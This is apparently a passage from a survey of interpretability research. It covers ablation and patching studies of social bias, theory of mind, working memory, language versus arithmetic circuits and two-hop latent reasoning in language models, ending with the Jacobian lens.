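Two studies from late 2026 applied similar methods to newer models in several languages. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) searched for neurons behind seven kinds of bias in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-3 4B and Olmo-3 7B. They raised each neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value and used the gradients to estimate how much the neuron widened the gap between a stereotyped answer and an alternative. They then set the activations of the neurons with the highest estimates to zero.

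To measure the effect, they used BBQ, a set of questions about two people from different groups. The questions they scored leave out the information needed to answer, so the correct response is "unknown". The bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share − 1)

where the stereotyped share is the proportion of stereotyped answers among those that name a person. If a model answers "unknown" 40% of the time and gives the stereotyped answer in 90% of the remaining cases, it scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

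Zeroing the neurons reduced this score by 85% in Llama, 22% in Gemma and 26% in Olmo. Scores on tests of general knowledge fell by 10.3, 4.4 and 1.5 percentage points. Llama had both the largest reduction in bias and the largest loss of ability, and the two might be connected. A model that picks between the two people at random has a stereotyped share of 50% and a bias score of zero, so some of Llama's improvement could come from guessing. A control with random neurons would help to separate guessing from a real reduction in bias. The closest comparison is zeroing neurons chosen because they were active mainly on one kind of biased text, which reduced bias by only 1% to 20%.

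*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin et al., 2026) compared where stereotype information is easiest to read with where it most influences the output in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Probes worked best in the middle layers, while estimated influence peaked at the final layer, 36% to 53% of the model's depth later. A late peak is partly expected because the residual stream at the end contains everything that earlier layers have added. But the result shows that the layer where a probe works best can be far from the layer where an edit will have the most effect.

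The same researchers selected features that responded differently to stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers, then ablated them one at a time on a separate benchmark. In one set of Llama features with readable labels, 123 of 139 clearly matched the right social category, such as age or disability. But an accurate label did not indicate how a feature affected bias. Across four sets of features, between 43% and 63% of ablations reduced bias, which is not far from chance. Ablating disability features from one of the Llama sets increased bias on average. No feature had a consistent effect across social categories, and only 6% to 18% had a consistent effect across languages.

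Ablating a single feature may also have little effect because other features can compensate. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) reports that ablating individual features changed the likelihood of stereotyped sentences by an average of 0.01% to 0.03%. The researchers take this as evidence that stereotypes depend on many redundant components. Backup heads cause the same problem in ordinary patching.

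The table below compares the main types of edit. The studies measured bias and ability in different ways, so only large differences mean much.

| Edit | Effect on bias | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the top 1% of edges (Prama and colleagues) | Down 3–36% | CoLA down 9–21%, HellaSwag down 7–64%, very large rise in perplexity |
| Corrupting 3,000 edges in Llama-2 (Chandna and colleagues) | Down 9–35% | CoLA down 0–7%, name recognition down 0–6% |
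| Zeroing neurons (Gamboa and colleagues) | Down 22–85% | General knowledge down 1.5–10.3 points |
| Zeroing 100 features per layer (Shan and Mueller) | Race down 34%, gender down 6% | Name accuracy down 2.1% for race, up 0.8% for gender |
| Moving race and gender directions to a midpoint (Karvonen and Marks) | Gaps of up to 11% reduced to below 2.5% | MMLU down 0.1–3.7 points |

Editing directions in a model's activations gives the best combination of reduced bias and preserved ability, at least for race and gender in hiring. This may be partly because the edit changes only two of the thousands of directions in each activation. By comparison, patching 1% of the edges in a Llama model changes all the information passing through more than 5,000 connections.

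### Is the bias localised?

Both EAP studies describe bias as localised, and there is a reasonable case for this. A small share of edges influences the bias score much more than random edges do. Ingroup and outgroup prompts share far more top edges than expected by chance, as do gender prompts with opposite meanings. Overlap with general language ability is not a strong objection, because a component can be part of a bias circuit without being used only for bias. GPT-2 also uses its greater-than components for price ranges and lists of years, and few people would say this makes the greater-than circuit less real. Random edges also turned out to matter about as much for general language ability as the top bias edges did.

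The changes between prompts are a bigger problem. If adding "As expected," replaces most of the edges, then the circuit is as specific to the sentence as to a bias about nationality. Chandna and colleagues found that training on Shakespeare can also replace most of the edges without changing the bias. The top 30 edges account for less than half of the score, even on the prompts used to find them. Karvonen and Marks applied the most successful edit at every token in every layer, so it does not depend on localisation.

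The evidence supports the claim that, for a given model, prompt format and metric, some edges influence the bias score far more than others. It does not show that a model stores its bias in one place, or that removing a particular set of edges would make it fairer in general. To show that, researchers would need to find edges on one set of prompts and then patch them on differently worded prompts about the same groups, with random edges as a control. Karvonen and Marks ran a comparable transfer test for directions, and Tumurchuluun and colleagues ran one for features, but neither EAP study ran one for edges.

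## Patching studies of false beliefs, working memory and other cognitive tasks

Most abilities that psychologists test, unlike bias, have a right answer to measure against. Psychologists have also spent decades designing control conditions that match a test in everything except the ability they want to measure, and patching requires such pairs of test and control.

### Turning a psychology task into matched prompts

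In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants can learn abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB from sequences of syllables, and recognise them in new syllables. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B a written version of this task in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each prompt has two complete examples of a pattern and a third that stops before its last word. The researchers drew the words at random, so the model could not use associations between words to find the answer. It completed 95% of the patterns correctly.

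They then paired prompts like these:

| Rule | First example | Second example | Incomplete example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cup lamp cup | tree road tree | fish door | fish |
| ABB | lamp cup cup | road tree tree | door fish | fish |

The answer is "fish" both times, but it repeats the first word under ABA and the second word under ABB. Suppose a researcher copies one attention head's output from the ABB run into the ABA run. If the head carries the word "fish", the answer stays the same. If it carries something like "repeat the second word", the answer should shift towards "door". Copying the answer from the ABB run could not cause this shift, because "door" is wrong for both prompts.

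Yang and colleagues scored each head by how far patching it moved the logit difference between the two words. They also used pairs with the same rule but the last two words swapped, which pick out heads that carry the word itself. Three groups of heads stood out:

- In early layers, heads at the end of each complete example attend to the earlier copy of the same word. They pass on that copy's position in the example, which amounts to labelling the word as A or B.
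- In middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt read these labels and predict which one comes next.
- In late layers, heads find the word with that label in the incomplete example and copy it to the output.

Ablating the highest-scoring heads in any group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Ablating the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost all the heads were ablated. The researchers call this symbol processing but note that the labels are not fully abstract, because the early and middle heads' outputs still contain some information about the specific words.

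### The false-belief task

The same approach works for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and intend. In the classic test, the Sally–Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict that Sally will look in the basket, a child has to consider where Sally believes the marble is rather than where it actually is.

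Many open models are not very good at reasoning about false beliefs. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 of them on 192 short passages. Only 14 responded reliably to whether a character had seen an object move. The best models chose the right location 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Larger models generally did better.

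Patching studies usually keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly, because the other prompts give them no successful behaviour to trace. They can explain how a model succeeds on a simple story better than why it fails on others.

### How lookbacks bind and retrieve beliefs

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The prompt asks what one of them believes a container holds, and tells the model to answer "unknown" if that character has no way of knowing. The paper traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct arrives at its answers in the most detail, and also studies Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

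In the central step, called a lookback, the model makes two copies of the same reference. One copy, the address, stays beside information that might be useful later, and the other, the pointer, goes to a later token where the model needs that information. An attention head then matches the pointer, as its query, with the address, as its key, and copies the information to the later token.

When the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the process goes like this:

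1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the characters and containers carry "ordering IDs", which record whether each came first or second in the story. Carla and the cup are both second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the token for each drink holds the IDs of its character and container alongside its own. "Coffee" is now bound to the second character and the second container.
3. The IDs for Carla and the cup also travel from the question to the final token. Attention heads match them with the IDs stored at "coffee" and bring back the drink's own ID, which means "second drink".
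4. The final token holds this ID in layers 34 to 52. Between layers 52 and 56, heads match it with "coffee" and retrieve the word.

One patch gives particularly clear evidence for the last two steps. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla and the cup come first and the drinks are new, so that the answer is "tea". They copied the final token's residual stream from this story into the original one. After layer 56, the patch changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea". Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so at these layers the patch must have carried "first drink" instead of the word "tea".

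If the story also says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model uses another lookback to give Bob access to what she did. Patching the sentence about visibility changed "unknown" to the correct drink in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. In the layers between, only patching both together worked, as one would expect if a pointer in one place has to match an address in the other. The researchers are less sure what this lookback retrieves. It may be the observed character's ordering ID, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to confirm this.

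The stories are a better test of who knows what than of false beliefs. Nobody refills a container, so a character can be ignorant of its contents but never wrong about them. The binding steps would also help answer a question that doesn't involve beliefs, such as what Carla put in the cup. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism on BigToM, a separate theory-of-mind dataset, but this does not show that the mechanism is specific to beliefs.

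### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Psychologists use outdated photographs as a control for this. Like Sally's belief, a photograph becomes outdated when someone moves the object it shows, but a photograph has no mind. In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Many researchers take this as evidence that humans have dedicated machinery for reasoning about minds.

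Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, ran this comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated parts of it on Gemma-2-27B-it. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the photograph version, the model has to say where a picture shows the truck. In a Python version, `b = a.copy()` creates a separate list that stays the same when `a` changes, while `b = a` creates an alias, a second name for the same list, so `b` changes with `a`.

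Like Yang and colleagues, the researchers varied the character's state of knowledge while keeping the correct answer fixed, because a simple comparison of false and true beliefs would change both. They paired a false-belief story in which the truck moves from Elm to Juniper with a true-belief story in which it moves from Juniper to Elm, so the correct answer is Elm in both. If a head carries the signal that Alice's belief is up to date, patching its output from the true-belief story into the false-belief story should push the answer towards Juniper.

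In Qwen, the heads that responded to divergence between belief and reality were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, and those that responded to the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Across all 1,920 heads, the two effects were only weakly correlated (r = 0.21). When the divergence and the answer changed together, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects (r = 0.98). The pattern was the same in Gemma.

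Largely the same heads tracked divergence in all three tasks. Their effects on belief stories correlated at 0.76 with those on photographs and 0.87 with those on code. To test whether the tasks also shared a signal, the researchers calculated, for each task, the average difference in 22 divergence heads' outputs between up-to-date and outdated prompts. They then used these differences to steer the heads on each task. The table shows the resulting shift in logits as a percentage of the shift produced by the task's own differences.

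| Prompts | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A direction from photographs worked slightly better on belief prompts than one from beliefs. Shuffling the directions among the heads almost eliminated the effect, so the size of the edit does not explain the transfer. Transfer to code, and from code to photographs, was much weaker, which suggests that the tasks share only part of the signal.

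The divergence signal seems to influence the answer by changing where the late heads attend. The researchers added four times the average difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts to the residual stream just before those heads. On true-belief prompts, this moved the heads' attention from the truck's current location to its old one, but the model answered with the old location only 31% of the time. The reverse edit on false-belief prompts changed the answer to the current location only 5% of the time. Restoring the late heads' original queries undid 58% of the logit shift from the first edit and 21% from the reverse edit, so the signal must also affect the answer in other ways.

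A simpler explanation is also possible: the heads could signal "use the earlier value" without representing whether anything is out of date, because the outdated answer in the belief and photograph stories is always the location mentioned first. The Python prompts varied which list item the question was about, and the heads' outputs matched the distinction between copy and alias much better than they matched the answer's position in the text. But these programs still give the old value before the new one, so the heads could still be signaling relative order.

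### Separating a value from the question about it

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, avoided this problem by randomising the order. Their prompts say, for example, that Anna believes the cup is blue and that in reality it is red, with either clause first. They then searched models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families for small subspaces of the activations that would change the answer when patched from another prompt.

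They found that one subspace holds the colour. A subspace trained to control answers about beliefs had 89% to 95% as much control over answers about reality, and vice versa. They call it a value slot because patching it changes which colour the model reports, but not whether the model answers according to belief or reality.

That selection happens at the end of the question, in subspaces the researchers call routers. They tested the routers by patching in activations from a prompt about a different object and colour, such as a belief that a hat is green. The model normally completed "The cup is" with "red", the true colour. After the patch, it answered "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, and never "green". The patch therefore transferred the choice to report the belief, but not the colour from the other prompt. It worked on every test prompt in all three model families. A router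 trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced" in the one model where they tested this.

Removing the belief router from an ordinary run of OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model relies on the router, at least for these short sentences.

In the same experiments, the routers for belief and reality were largely separate. But in a companion paper, the same researchers report that models use the same router for beliefs, fiction, hypothetical situations and different times. That fits Sahin and colleagues' finding that models use many of the same heads for photographs and code as for beliefs.

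### Belief reasoning and pragmatic understanding

People also seem to use theory of mind for pragmatics, understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words. To recognise "lovely weather" as a joke when it is said during a storm, a listener has to consider what the speaker believes and intends. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use shared components for theory of mind and pragmatics.

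Researchers adapted a method from brain imaging to find units (single coordinates of a layer's output) whose values differed between stories requiring theory of mind and control stories, including ones about outdated photographs. In each of 20 models, they set these units to zero, up to 1% of the model's total, and compared the result with zeroing an equal number of units that differed least.

Zeroing the theory-of-mind units reduced performance on both theory of mind and pragmatics, but only slightly more than the control did. In the researchers' regression, the total effect on theory of mind was 0.25, which was 0.06 more than the control's, and the total effect on pragmatics was 0.30, which was 0.07 more. Zeroing almost any set of units this large may therefore cause most of the drop.

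The selected units may not be specific to social reasoning either. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no clear drop on tests of general language, but their estimates were too uncertain to show that performance on pragmatics fell more. Performance on entity tracking (following objects and their states) fell by about as much as performance on theory of mind and pragmatics. The results therefore support the idea that belief reasoning and pragmatics share some machinery, but it could be general machinery for tracking where things are.

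### A readout bottleneck in working memory

Working memory is the ability to hold a few pieces of information in mind and use them. A standard test is the N-back task, in which people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. In a 2-back task, the final letter of "r, t, k, r" is not a match, because the letter two positions back is "t". The "r" three positions back is a lure, which people often mistake for a match.

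Language models make the same mistake, which is surprising because the whole series stays in their input. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Gong measured performance by d′, the distance between a model's responses to matches and non-matches in units of their spread, which is 0 at chance. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. On the 2-back task, models accepted 79% of lures one position off, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

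One possible cause is imprecise attention, which makes the model retrieve a neighbouring letter instead of the target. Another is that the model attends to the target, but information about other letters interferes with its decision. To test this, Gong first identified the most important heads by activation patching on pairs of sequences that differed only in the target letter. When models missed a true match, these heads had attended to the wrong place only 16%, 7% and 8% of the time at N = 2, 3 and 4.

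On lures, the heads usually attended to the wrong letter, probably because they search for a letter that matches the current one. But the models also contained the information needed to reject the lure. On the 2-back task, a probe on the residual stream distinguished matches from lures almost perfectly, while the models' answers did so only slightly better than chance.

A probe cannot show which information a model uses, so Gong also edited the activations. In the main edit, Gong found the directions that encode which letter is present and halved the activations along them for every earlier letter except the target.

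| Edit | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpening attention in the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Halving letter information outside the target | +0.60 |
| Halving a random subspace of the same size | −0.03 |
| Removing the target's letter information | −1.54 |
| Replacing the top ten heads' outputs with averages | −0.93 |
| Doing the same to ten random heads in those layers | 0.00 |

Halving the other letters' information helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. In Qwen2.5-14B, it raised d′ on the 3-back task from 1.60 to 3.38. The edit reduced false alarms without much change in correct matches, as one would expect if the other letters were interfering.

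This is strong evidence that information about other letters causes errors, but weaker evidence about which step the model gets wrong. The researcher must know which letter is the target to make the edit, so the edit does part of the task for the model. A model that only checked whether a letter had appeared recently would also improve, because the target would be the clearest letter left. Gong therefore uses the edit as a causal test, not as a practical fix.

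The limit doesn't seem to come from the transformer architecture. Gong trained small two-layer transformers on the task, and those with a suitable position encoding scored above 4.5 at every N. *Unable to Forget* (2025) also attributes models' working-memory limits to interference rather than input length. In its experiments, telling models to forget earlier information helped only slightly.

### Are language and arithmetic separate?

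Some people with severe aphasia can no longer understand complex grammar but can still do arithmetic, which suggests the two abilities rely on different parts of the brain. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) looked for a similar separation in five Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models with up to 8 billion parameters.

They used EAP with integrated gradients to find a circuit for each of ten tasks, keeping the top 2.5% of edges. They then measured how many edges each pair of circuits shared and how well each circuit performed the other's task when all edges outside the circuit were corrupted.

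The tasks included good controls for format. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar, but the circuit for spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" in words was different. The circuits therefore depended more on the task than on the prompt's format.

Arithmetic circuits generally performed badly on language tasks, and language circuits on arithmetic tasks, even when the tasks had a similar structure. For example, one task was to identify which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and another was to identify the main word of the innermost phrase in "many students study". Neither task's circuit could do the other task. Calculating and spelling out were less clearly separated, because in Llama-3.1-8B the spelling-out circuit could also calculate reasonably well.

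Low overlap between circuits is not unusual, however. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found that circuits for grammar and for broader abilities seldom overlapped, and that the components they shared were mostly MLPs. The researchers also found no single region responsible for all aspects of grammar. Grammar circuits resembled each other more clearly when tested on each other's tasks.

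Patching can also make abilities look more separate than they are. If a model uses the same components to read every sentence, those components may behave alike on the clean and corrupted prompts and so appear in neither circuit. They also keep working when a researcher tests one circuit on the other task, because the corrupted activations still contain most of the sentence. Zeroing units, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did, can instead damage shared components and make distinct abilities look connected. The two results therefore contradict each other less than they seem to.

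### An ability, a general routine or a shortcut?

A circuit for a psychological task might implement something like the human ability, such as reasoning about minds. It might instead be a general routine that is useful for many tasks, or a shortcut that works only because of how researchers wrote the prompts.

A shortcut should fail when the wording, order or symbols change. A general routine should survive those changes and also appear in tasks that have the same structure but don't need the ability. A mechanism specific to the ability should survive the changes but not appear in those other tasks. The studies ran different parts of this comparison:

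| Control | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | Yang and colleagues | 95% correct |
| Random order of belief and reality | Steele and colleagues | Router still works |
| Different verbs for believing | Steele and colleagues | Router still works in the one model tested |
| Chat format instead of a list | Gong | Same decline with N |
| Digits or number words | Kisako and colleagues | Similar circuits |
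| Same structure without a mind | Sahin and colleagues | Similar heads, partly shared signal |
| Effect on other abilities | Tsvilodub and colleagues | Entity tracking also suffers |

For false beliefs, the evidence favours a general routine in which the model stores a value, tracks whether a source such as a belief, a photograph or a copied list still matches the current state of the world, and retrieves the old or new value accordingly. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't rule out additional components specific to beliefs, and that a sufficiently abstract template could explain their results.

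Working memory is the strongest case for a human-like ability, because the models make the same kinds of errors as people, and interference is also a cause of errors in some theories of human memory. But similar errors can have different causes. Gong could look inside the models to tell whether they had found the wrong letter or misused the right one, which is much harder to do in people.

All these prompts are so regular that models may still be solving them with shortcuts. Sahin and colleagues used only three story templates. They cite work by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, who generated more varied stories and selected those that were difficult for models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on these stories, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell to zero.

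A question about nested beliefs can have many levels and still be simple to solve. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is just where it went. The researchers counted how many separate events each question depends on, and found that only 2.5% of the questions with four levels of belief in Hi-ToM, an existing benchmark, depended on four events.

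They then wrote questions in which every level depends on a different event. Average accuracy across four recent models fell from 73.5% with one level to 20.0% with four. The best model, GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. People answered only 6.7% correctly at four levels, although they could not reread the stories. A model's failure on these questions is therefore not evidence that it lacks a human ability. Passing the easier questions is weak evidence of such an ability.

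Most of the models' difficulty seems to come from combining information. When You and colleagues had the same models convert each story into a record of who saw what, and used a simple program to answer from that record, average accuracy across all levels was 76.6%. The best prompting methods reached about 55%.

The circuits described here mostly cover one level of belief and one change in the world. Steele and colleagues have early evidence that a belief about a belief uses the same value slot with a different router, but the router result comes from a single model. A stronger test of the general routine would patch the divergence heads in stories with several moves, conflicting messages and more than two possible answers. It should also include stories the model gets wrong, to show whether the routine fails or the model doesn't use it.

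## Controlled tests of two-step recall

Answering a two-hop question requires an unstated intermediate fact. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a person works out that the animal is a spider and then recalls that spiders have eight legs. Researchers call the spider the bridge entity. A model that uses a chain of thought can write "spider" and continue from there. It is harder to know what happens when the model has to answer in a single pass through its layers.

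A model may answer a two-step question correctly in at least three ways. It may chain the two facts, rely on a memorised association between web-spinning and eight legs, which often appear together in text, or guess a common answer of the right type. For some questions, all three could explain a correct answer. For example, the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born is the United States, which is also her own country and a good guess for any Olympics.

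### Removing the shortcuts

One way to rule out shortcuts is to combine real facts that nobody is likely to have combined before. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, did this by linking facts through numbers. One question is which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Greenblatt used question templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. Greenblatt also avoided phrases like "the 17th US president", which appear so often with "Andrew Johnson" that a model hardly needs a separate step to link the two.

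OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. With three hops, they scored 3.9%, 7% and 34%, and with four hops every model was at or near chance. The newest of these models came out in late 2025, so current models may do better. Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because its reasoning can't be turned off. Greenblatt wrote the start of its answers and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning could have gone undetected.

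The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that counted from 1 to 300 after the question. Without this filler, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%, and Opus 4's to 17% and 5%. The filler gives a model more token positions to compute at but doesn't let it run more layers in sequence, because a position can only read what earlier positions computed in lower layers. It may help by letting the model try the same lookup several times in parallel, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

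Another way to rule out shortcuts is to invent the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts, such as that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python. When asked who created Kevin's favourite language, the models often answered correctly. No earlier text could have linked this Kevin to Python's creator, so the result is good evidence of two-step recall. But the models failed to combine two invented facts learned separately. They succeeded when both facts appeared together in training or in the prompt, although training on both together might also teach a model a direct link that skips the middle step.

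Having the facts in the prompt does not always help. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used prompts with three people's birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question that required combining them. Picking one of the three years at random gives 33.3% accuracy, and no model reliably beat that, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. The largest models showed the first signs of the ability, but adding 500 tokens of background text mostly removed their advantage.

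This kind of guessing can be a stage in training. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on similar prompts with distracting statements. The model guessed among the possible answers for a long time, then its accuracy jumped to 100%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, chained two or three lookups perfectly when Greenblatt gave it full tables of the relevant facts and repeated the prompt, although exact text matching is enough to solve that version.

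### Why the order of the layers matters

Models seem to recall facts largely in their MLPs, and each token position passes through every layer only once. Suppose a model works out "spider" at layer 20, but the weights that turn "spider" into "eight legs" are in layer 12. By the time the model has the bridge entity, it has already passed the layer it needs. To answer in one pass, it must store the second fact in a later layer than the one where it resolves the first.

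Learning the facts separately does not guarantee this. A direct question about spiders supplies the word "spider" at the first layer, early enough for the model to use a fact stored in layer 12. Writing out a chain of thought also solves the problem, because "spider" then becomes part of the input.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) tested this explanation with back-patching, which inserts an activation from a later layer at an earlier layer on the same prompt. In the example, inserting the layer 20 activation at layer 10 would give the model another chance to use layer 12. Back-patching corrected some of the models' wrong answers. On those questions, the models probably had the information they needed but resolved the bridge entity too late to use it. This result does not show how models reach the answers they get right without back-patching.

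Greenblatt's results on sums also fit the layer-order explanation. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when it had to add two recalled numbers, which it can look up in parallel, but only 7.3% of the time when it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. These models surely know most elements by number, so an ordinary extra lookup should have lowered their accuracy only slightly, but this lookup can start only after the addition.

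### Learning to combine facts from scratch

Large models are trained on so much text that researchers rarely know which facts appeared together in it. In 2024 Boshi Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training small transformers on invented facts. They linked two-hop reasoning to "grokking", in which a model first memorises its training examples and starts to generalise only after much more training.

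Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used the same kind of data to find out why models can still fail after this long training. They created 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, 40,000 in total, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions. They left 5% of the facts out of these questions, so the model learned those facts only as single facts.

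The model quickly memorised the training questions and much later began to answer new ones. Its success depended on whether the training questions had used the second fact. The table also gives the accuracy of a modified, "looped" transformer.

| Facts used in two-hop training | Ordinary transformer | Looped GPT-type model, invented facts | Looped Llama-type model, Wikidata facts |
|---|---|---|---|
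| Both | Perfect after long training | 100% | 99% |
| Second only | Partial success, later still | 97% | 98% |
| First only | Near chance | 97% | 74% |
| Neither | Near chance | 84% | 62% |

Patching helped to explain the successes. The ordinary transformer had identified the bridge entity by layer 5. The researchers replaced its activation at that layer with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. Early in training, the model usually answered incorrectly after this swap. Later it answered correctly increasingly often, as its accuracy on new questions also rose. The model had apparently learned to represent an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it.

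The failures came from the upper layers. When the model recalls a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only have to convert it into output. A linear map from layer 5 to the final layer reproduced this conversion almost perfectly. The same kind of map fit much worse for two-hop questions, because the upper layers also had to do the second lookup. The upper layers had never learned to do this lookup for facts the model had seen only in isolation.

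The looped transformer runs the same four layers twice, so it should be able to look up on the second pass anything it can look up on the first. Its much higher accuracy supports the layer-order explanation, although the 62% and 74% results show that looping does not fully solve the problem.

The same account could explain Balesni and colleagues' results. Python's creator appears in many contexts in training data, so models may be able to retrieve facts about him in later layers, while a fact learned in a short round of fine-tuning may be available only in earlier layers. This is a guess about large models based on very small ones, but it predicts the observed pattern.

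### Longer chains don't follow the order so neatly

If models resolve hops one at a time, each bridge entity should become readable before the answer that depends on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Layer-Order Inversion*, 2026) tested this in GPT-J-6B and Llama-3 8B on questions with up to four hops. They used Patchscopes, a method that involves copying an activation into a placeholder in another prompt and checking what text the model generates from it.

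On two-hop questions, Llama-3 recalled the bridge entity before the answer, as expected. The bridge entity first became readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the token naming the question's subject, and the answer became readable at layer 10.1, at the last token. But on four-hop questions, the answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. The researchers suggest that models recall many related facts at once in their early layers and select among them later. An answer recalled early can then influence the selection.

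An answer that appears before the steps leading to it looks more like association than chaining. Patchscopes is an imperfect test of this because it runs the copied activation through the model again, and the model could work out some of the entities during that second run. Even when a model answers correctly, it may be combining chaining and association. The simple order, in which the steps come before the answer, seems to describe two-hop recall well but not latent reasoning in general.

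### Reading the middle fact with the Jacobian lens

Zhang and colleagues found the bridge entity with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix at a middle layer to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. The logit lens assumes that every layer represents a concept in the same direction as the final layer does. This is often false in earlier layers, so the method works badly there.

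The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the difference. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ changes the stream at the end of the network. The matrix of these effects is called a Jacobian. They averaged it over token positions and 1,000 text sequences:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

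where *h* is the residual stream, *t* is the position of the change and *t′* is that position or any later one. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual final steps:

scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

For example, suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0) in the unembedding matrix but (0, 1) in a middle layer. For an activation of (0, 2), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. If the Jacobian swaps the two coordinates, the activation becomes (2, 0), and the score before the final normalisation and softmax is 2. Averaging over many texts matters because the effect on a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with computation specific to that prompt.

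On the web-spinning question, the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* demonstrates the lens on the same question with an open Qwen model. The lens can also show several steps in order. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top of the readout was first 21, then 42 about 8% of the network's depth later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

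### Why a readout needs an intervention

The J-lens is built from causal effects averaged over other texts, so finding a concept in its readout, as with a probe, does not show that the model uses that concept to answer the current question.

An experiment with Spanish passages showed that a concept can be readable in a model's activations during a task even when changing it doesn't affect the result. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often while Sonnet 4.5 did four tasks: naming the language, naming a famous author who wrote in it, continuing the passage, and checking for a switch to another language. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations, only the first two results changed. The model called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted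 French sentence.

To make such a swap, the researchers take the lens directions for two words, *v*ₛ and *v*ₜ, and measure how much of each is in the activation. If these amounts are *c*ₛ and *c*ₜ, the new activation is

h′ = h + (cₜ − cₛ)vₛ + (cₛ − cₜ)vₜ

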